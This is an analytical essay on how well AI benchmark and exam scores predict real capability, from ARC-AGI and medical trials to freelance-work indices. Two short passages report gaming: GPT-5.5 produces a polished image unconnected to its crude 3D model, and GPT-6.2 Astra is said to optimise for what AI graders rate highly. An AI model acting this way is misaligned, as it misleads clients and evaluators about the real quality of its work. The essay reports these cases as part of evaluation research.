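### Chess positions that no normal game would reach

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, varied how familiar chess positions were and measured how well OpenAI's models played them. They used 500 positions of each of these kinds:

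- common openings, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million master games;
- positions after ten random legal moves from the start, none of which occur in the database;
- boards with ten pieces per side placed at random.

They measured each move by its centipawn loss, which is how much worse it makes the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. They tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with a moderate amount:

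| Positions | Average loss, minimal reasoning | Average loss, moderate reasoning | Reasoning tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common openings | 51 | 12 | 3,400 |
| After ten random moves | 466 | 69 | 11,800 |
| Pieces placed at random | 873 | 299 | 17,000 |

The paper gives the losses of 12 and 299, and the other four can be calculated from its averages and percentages. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 played openings like an advanced player but lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move on the random boards. With minimal reasoning, it often broke the rules. Its legal moves on the random boards were no better than random legal moves, while in common openings they were about four times better.

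Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has memorised. Their evidence is that each token of reasoning reduced loss by a much smaller percentage on random boards than in common openings. But that result depends on using percentages. GPT-5 had little loss left to remove in common openings, so a small reduction there was a large percentage. Measured in centipawns, reasoning helped most on the random boards, where memory was least useful. A thousand tokens removed about 34 centipawns of loss there, compared with about 12 in common openings.

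The decline in play is much clearer than its cause. Random boards are chaotic as well as unfamiliar, so a careless move may lose a queen. Comparing the models with random play partly accounts for this, but no people played the same positions, so we don't know how much human play would have declined. Pleiss and colleagues also projected that progress on unfamiliar positions would nearly stop within two model generations. They warned that this projection rested on only two steps, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

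### Video games and ordinary benchmarks

A well-known game can also be informative if scores on it correlate with scores on other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games and compared eight of the models' game results with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. Scores in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding scores. Scores in the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* correlated strongly with language scores, and scores in Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 correlated with pattern recognition scores.

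Eight models are too few to establish which abilities each game requires. The three that did not use extended reasoning all scored zero in Sokoban, even with special software to help them, while the five reasoning models scored between 2.3 and 8. Almost any test on which reasoning models do better would correlate with these scores. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts how the models rank in each game from five kinds of benchmark. Its predictions correlated with the actual ranking at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Even the close fit for Sokoban is weak evidence, because a formula with six adjustable numbers can fit eight models closely by chance.

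A training experiment in the same paper shows that such a correlation may be weak evidence of transfer. Sokoban skill correlated with mathematics and coding across models, but training a small Qwen model on a simplified Sokoban improved neither. The model's score on school word problems went from 89.5 to 89.0 per cent, and its score on database questions fell from 25.0 to 17.5. The word-problem score had little room to rise, but the database score had much more. Training did raise the model's score on a simulated shopping website, from 7.0 to 19.1.

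Scores on the games also depend heavily on the test setup. The special software, which turned most of the games' screens into text and kept a record of recent moves, raised the share of runs that beat random play from 60 to 87 per cent. Much of the apparent weakness at planning was therefore a problem with seeing the screen or remembering earlier moves.

Familiarity also affected the results. In *Ace Attorney*, models tended to score higher when their output was closer to fans' online transcripts. This relationship disappeared when the researchers hid the characters' names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason. The rankings then followed the quality of the models' reasoning.

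### Thirty attempts at the same board game

A model can play an unfamiliar game well at first without being able to learn from playing it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, the repeated board-game test mentioned earlier. Models play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours.

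Each model gets the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map. It plays 10 or 30 times and can take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs count towards its result, so it can experiment early on without lowering its score. In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. An expert completed 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models completed far fewer. Models' results had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because their starting scores were higher.

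The models' mistakes suggest why they did not learn. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which left them about eight rounds a day instead of the expert's fifteen. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, and each model used one kind in at least half of its practice games.

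Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, and they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more detailed steps helped more. The models could therefore use good advice to some extent, but they didn't discover the strategies themselves in 30 attempts.

EBR-bench separates learning from initial skill better than a single exam can, but its comparison with people is much weaker. The expert score comes from one player's account of one playthrough, and the beginner range of 0 to 8 objectives is Epoch's guess. Nobody has shown how quickly beginners improve. The models might also have done better with other software, although coding tools made no significant difference in Epoch's informal trials.

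### What ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 require

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are also meant to measure learning on new tasks. The second version, from March 2025, still uses coloured grids but has more complicated rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with half a minute on the first version.

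In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation replaced fixed puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, so has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

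The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a strong but typical person finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first level, as efficiently as a person, scores 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

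The best models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent in March 2026, so they either rarely got past the introductory levels or used many unnecessary actions on them. Ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two finished every level. The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

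Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100 per cent figure in November, and Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3 figure.

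In the standard setup, the model can carry notes between turns but loses its private reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises it when the conversation gets long. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points without any change to the model. Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for this test. On that view, the lower scores are partly due to the model losing its reasoning after each action.

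With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It also wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan. This is strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game efficiently. In the published EBR-bench results, models showed almost no learning, but those models were older and the game was much longer. Running GPT-6.2 Astra through 30 games of *Earthborne Rangers* would show whether it can also learn the longer game.

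### General progress or targeted training

The rise in ARC scores could come from better learning in general or from practice on similar puzzles. For the first two versions, the Foundation believes that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that little in the tests was new to the models. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently seen ARC material before, though not necessarily the test puzzles, which are private.

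Scores on version 2 also rose with specialised methods. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent in 2025 at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that repeatedly improved its solutions using Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent at $30 per puzzle. In December 2026, four teams passed 85 per cent in the annual competition; the previous year's winner had scored 24 per cent. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), its system scored 91.25 per cent using open-source AI and no internet access. Such a system can be excellent at inferring rules from coloured grids but not useful for much else.

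Version 3 makes targeted training harder because only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and mostly work differently. In early experiments, one team studied a few public games and then wrote special software around Claude Opus 4.6. The software raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the score on another game stayed at zero.

However, developers can still generate thousands of new games in the same style and train on those. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition on version 3 scored 72.56 per cent with a system that runs offline. This is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of private games. A high score therefore doesn't require a system as broadly capable as Astra.

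General progress probably explains part of Astra's rise, because the model also improved elsewhere. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra scored 57.9 per cent on a software test, compared with 37.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers train heavily on software too, so the gains on both tests could come from separate work on each. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

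Even if it did, the model had to work out new rules in each private game, which is a wider skill than playing any one game. That skill is still narrower than learning a job, because the games are small and closed, each action has a visible result, and success is unambiguous. ASCII.jp reports that ARC Prize itself does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

### The car-wash question

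In early 2026, people shared a question online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Some models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Walking would be sensible advice for almost any other short trip, so the question tests whether a model notices the one fact that makes the familiar answer wrong, much like Dreyfus's example of the racehorse with an allergy.

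A wrong answer shows that a model can miss an obvious fact, but one question can't show how often this happens. People shared the car wash question because models got it wrong, and they rarely share the ordinary questions that models get right. The question also became less informative as it spread. A model that now answers correctly may have better common sense, or its training data may have included the question. To distinguish the two, testers need new questions of the same kind, such as whether to carry a flat bicycle tyre to the repair shop or leave it at home.

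### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, turned this kind of question into a benchmark. They started with failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the ability involved, and wrote new questions for each ability. For example, a model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

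The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models several times on each question. The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly on every try to pass a family, those five passed an average of 85.8 per cent of families, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one passed only 18.6 per cent.

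Some of this drop occurs because a stricter test gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose a family requires 16 correct answers, four for each version, and the model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would pass only 61 per cent of the families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. The same models solved every family when they needed to succeed only once in several tries, so they had some ability at all of the tasks but were unreliable at particular ones.

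Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). The exam has 316 questions with pictures and 228 without, but this explains only part of the difference, because the error rate was at least twice as high on questions with pictures. A model can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer if it misreads the picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text.

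These results support Moravec's observation that perception is hard for machines. But the best models failed only 2 to 4 per cent of single tries, so the exam does not show that they generally lack common sense.

How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the scores. In May and June 2026, they tried each original question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be easy to explain, and a failure had to look absurd. The exam therefore contains more questions that are hard for models than a random sample of questions people find easy would, and its error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use.

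The filter was not very strict, though. If every model had a 5 per cent chance of error on each try, 64 per cent of questions would produce at least one mistake in 20 tries, so many questions may have passed because of a single chance mistake. The filter also puts the five models used for selection at a disadvantage, since their mistakes determined which questions stayed. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Part of that gain could come from comparing newer models with the ones used for selection.

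Google keeps 432 of the questions private to prevent contamination, and is inviting the public to submit new ones that models fail. The new questions will keep the exam difficult, but they make scores on successive versions harder to compare. A model could become more reliable and still get the same score if people kept replacing the questions it had learned to answer. To find out how often models fail at easy tasks in general, testers would have to choose the questions before seeing any model's answers.

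## Exam scores compared with professional work

A professional exam tests only a small part of a job. Someone who takes the American bar exam has already spent years meeting deadlines, dealing with people and noticing when something looks wrong, so the examiners have little need to test those skills. A language model may have the knowledge without those skills, so its exam score could be a worse guide to its work than the same score would be for a person.

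A model that passes an occupation's exam can still do the work badly for four reasons:

- **Missing ability.** The work needs something the exam doesn't test, such as judging which of a client's problems matters most.
- **Poor interaction with people.** The model knows the answer, but its user leaves out a vital fact or ignores good advice.
- **Unreliability over long tasks.** The model can do every step but makes a mistake somewhere along the way.
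- **Lack of access or tools.** The model can't open the files, run the software or telephone the client.

A model that does well on exams may still fail at professional work because it lacks an ability, a tool or information. Only a missing ability is direct evidence that narrow skill has not led to higher capability. A model that can't open a drawing file, for example, might still have excellent judgement about buildings. But the reasons overlap. A good doctor asks for the facts a patient leaves out, so a model that doesn't ask lacks an ability as well as the facts.

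### Medical exams and medical advice

According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, nearly half of more than 500 studies of clinical AI tested it on exam-style questions, and only 5 per cent used real clinical data.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared exam questions with practical use. In late 2024 they gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

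The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
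| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted health websites, chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming relevant conditions.

Correct answers got lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when they read the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of their conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5 per cent of their answers, so they did not use the correct suggestion in about half of the conversations that contained one.

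Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 39 per cent were relevant, which is hardly better than picking suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

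Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. On several conditions, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Some conditions had few questions (tinnitus had six), which adds random error that would weaken any correlation. The size of the drop from exam scores to users' results is therefore better established than the absence of a relationship between them.

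When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the participants did. Its results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

Most of the gap in this trial therefore comes from interaction. But the models' results without users suggest that they also lack an ability, because they were much better at naming a condition than at deciding how urgently it needed treatment. The scoring exaggerates this difference, since any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct, but only one of the five levels of care did. The models are also two years old. A newer one might ask users about missing symptoms, which would reduce the loss from interaction but not necessarily improve its judgment of urgency.

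Even doctors can fail to get the full benefit of a language model's diagnostic ability. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions from patients, so the results did not depend on whether anyone followed the advice. They found problems in 21.6 per cent of Claude's answers and 43.2 per cent of Llama's. Depending on the chatbot, between 5 and 13 per cent of answers were unsafe. The doctors were looking for failures, but these rates still suggest that the chatbots of that time gave worse advice than their exam scores implied.

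### The bar exam and legal work

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined this figure in 2024 and found that it seemed to be based on February sittings in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Compared with July's candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Compared only with people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

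GPT-4 still passed, so the correction mattered mainly for what passing implied about legal work. GPT-4 was weakest on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's writing.

Newer legal tests are closer to legal work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes one called Harvey LAB-AA. The model gets a detailed brief, finds the relevant facts in several documents and writes work that must meet every requirement. Work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

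A bar exam could hardly have predicted that difference, because a model passed it in 2023 and it no longer distinguishes the best models. Epoch's general index would not have predicted it either, since the two models have roughly equal scores at the top of it. The scoring rule probably magnifies the difference, because work with one false citation scores no higher than work that is wrong throughout. That rule is often reasonable for legal practice, where a court may not excuse even one false citation.

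### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of American output. These are the occupations in those sectors that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which would take an expert about seven hours each.

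For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation spent more than an hour on each comparison of a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best: 47.6 per cent of its work was judged as good as the expert's or better. Because ties count in the model's favour, a second expert of equal skill would score at least 50 per cent. By this measure, the best model was already close to professionals in 2025.

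GPT-5 lost to the experts mainly because of formatting errors, so some of the remaining gap had little to do with professional judgement. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work, including by looking at images of the finished pages, the squares disappeared and its success rate against the experts rose by 5 percentage points. The model could already inspect its files this way, but it did so in only 15 per cent of runs before the instruction, compared with 97 per cent after it.

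GDPval also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. Each task comes with all the necessary context, and the model answers once, without talking to anyone. Performance fell when the prompts gave less context. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge or on communication between people, where some of the disputed higher capabilities matter most.

OpenAI has since built a second version for internal use, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

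### The Remote Labor Index

A benchmark of freelance work published in October 2025, the same month as GDPval, gave a very different impression. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs, games and data analysis. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

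| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Source | Professionals wrote tasks based on their work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

GPT-5 was among the models in both studies, so a difference in general capability can't explain the gap. The gap is probably due to the kind of work, since the Remote Labor Index has far more video, 3D design and other visual work than the other study. The AI systems tested on it succeeded mostly at sound editing, making images, writing reports and writing code for charts.

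Of the systems' deliverables, 17.6 per cent had corrupt or unusable files, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 45.6 per cent were of poor quality; some had more than one of these problems. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Corrupt files may reflect poor tools, while childlike drawings seem more likely to reflect a lack of ability. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the systems' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when this required watching a video or moving through a 3D scene.

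The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two people who each accepted a random 3 per cent of the work would agree about as often. The researchers also audited every deliverable that judges had accepted, which is a better safeguard. Outsiders can inspect only the ten public projects, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* labels the benchmark "Not enough info" instead of judging its quality.

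Scores were soon much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 for Claude Fable 5. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, scores had reached 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better tools account for an unknown part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the model then revised it. Differences between models tested with this setup are more likely to reflect ability, although Fable 5 had three times the budget per project because it costs more to run.

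Tools don't explain every failure. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of the room, it made a crude, misshapen model and then used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture that wasn't based on the model. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied.

### Judging work that has no answer key

That bathroom also shows why professional work is expensive to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human decisions on earlier models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it would be useful for comparing them, but it greatly overstated how close they were to replacing a freelancer.

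Overestimates like these could become more common if training teaches models to score well with automated graders. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

Checklists have a different weakness in that they can miss some of what makes one piece of work better than another. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that a design could satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. In a comparison published by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same checklist score on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, at 61.2 and 61.8 per cent. But their Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, are 1800 and 1611. That gap means Opus would win about 75 per cent of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−189/400))).

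### Time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half. The model may finish much faster than a person.

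The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon is still far from reliable. If β were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the model would have an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person 5.4 hours, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about eight minutes. An employer who needs dependable results can therefore delegate only tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

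Repeating even a short task can show that a model is unreliable. This matters in professional work because a client would soon stop trusting an analyst whose answer to the same question changed from day to day. On a test that involves finding and calculating figures from real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, with independent errors, would do about as well (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

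Epoch AI reports that the logarithm of the time horizon correlated strongly with its general index of benchmark scores until METR's tasks became too easy to separate the best models. This is good evidence that short tests can track success at longer software tasks. But developers train models heavily on software, and a program can check much of the result, so the relationship may not hold for other professional work.

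METR's results probably don't extend to other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises their widespread use to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The Remote Labor Index supports that criticism, because models succeed there no less often on projects that take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A single task length therefore doesn't describe what a model can do across such varied work.

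Extending the measurements to longer tasks is also expensive. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

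METR's November report also finds that models are improving at work that is hard to score, which counts against the idea that progress stops wherever a program can't check the answer. However, improvement is a weaker finding than a time horizon. Models usually match or beat people in the report's clearest comparisons, but those comparisons are on coding and optimisation.

### Whole jobs

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark. They also argue that even very high scores would not mean a model could take over a profession, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. In most jobs, someone first has to work out what needs doing.

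Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 realistic tasks from its own work in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models could "not yet" automate its work. Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

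In November Epoch tested newer models, and none of the six met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This result is more relevant to the question than another exam score would be, because nobody wrote the work as a test for AI. But it comes from one small organisation, and pass/fail grading doesn't show how far short of the standard each model fell.

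Other users are more impressed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about parks and water projects before they go out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues.

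That is a loosely specified task, and the model had to plan and use judgement to get that far. Whether its judgement was good depends on whether customers pay, which no one could know at launch. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

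Epoch AI's polling is consistent with this. It found that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. That may be because AI can't do the whole task, but an employer's rules or a lack of access to company files could have the same effect.

### How far work lags behind exams

GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023. About two and a half years later, the best model came close to matching professionals on GDPval's self-contained tasks. In November 2026, the best model still produced acceptable work on fewer than half of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The lag between passing an exam and doing professional work therefore depends on what counts as work. These dates are only a rough guide to that lag, because few of the projects involve law.

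Part of the lag comes from scoring. An exam candidate gets marks for each correct answer, whereas a client accepts or rejects a whole project. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a model gets each part right independently with the same probability. The model must get 69 per cent of parts right to complete 2.5 per cent of projects, 83 per cent to complete 15.8 per cent, and 92 per cent to complete 41.3 per cent. If accuracy on the parts improved steadily, models would complete almost no projects for years, and then their completion rate would rise rapidly.

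The first results from the Remote Labor Index fit this pattern. Nearly all the work was unacceptable, but in head-to-head comparisons the newer models' work was generally closer to acceptable than the older models'. The work can therefore improve while the success rate stays near zero, and exam scores may rise before the success rate does, even when the same abilities improve both.

For current models, though, exam scores are a poor guide to differences in work. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Anthropic gives these scores, with models allowed to use tools on the exam:

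| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

Exam and freelance scores correlate at 0.74 across the four models, but at −0.20 without Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra was ten points behind Opus 5.5 on the exam but level with it on freelance work. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by 8.6 points while the share of acceptable projects more than doubled. Four models are too few to show whether the scores are related, but someone who knew only the exam scores would have badly misjudged the increase in acceptable projects.

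The gap between exams and work has clearly narrowed on the Remote Labor Index, but it may not have narrowed everywhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Medicine has no comparable series of results, because the trial by Bean and colleagues tested only models from 2024.

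The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is strong evidence that models can improve quickly at work that human judges have to grade. It is much weaker evidence that better exam skills caused the improvement, because developers now train models directly for professional work. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents.
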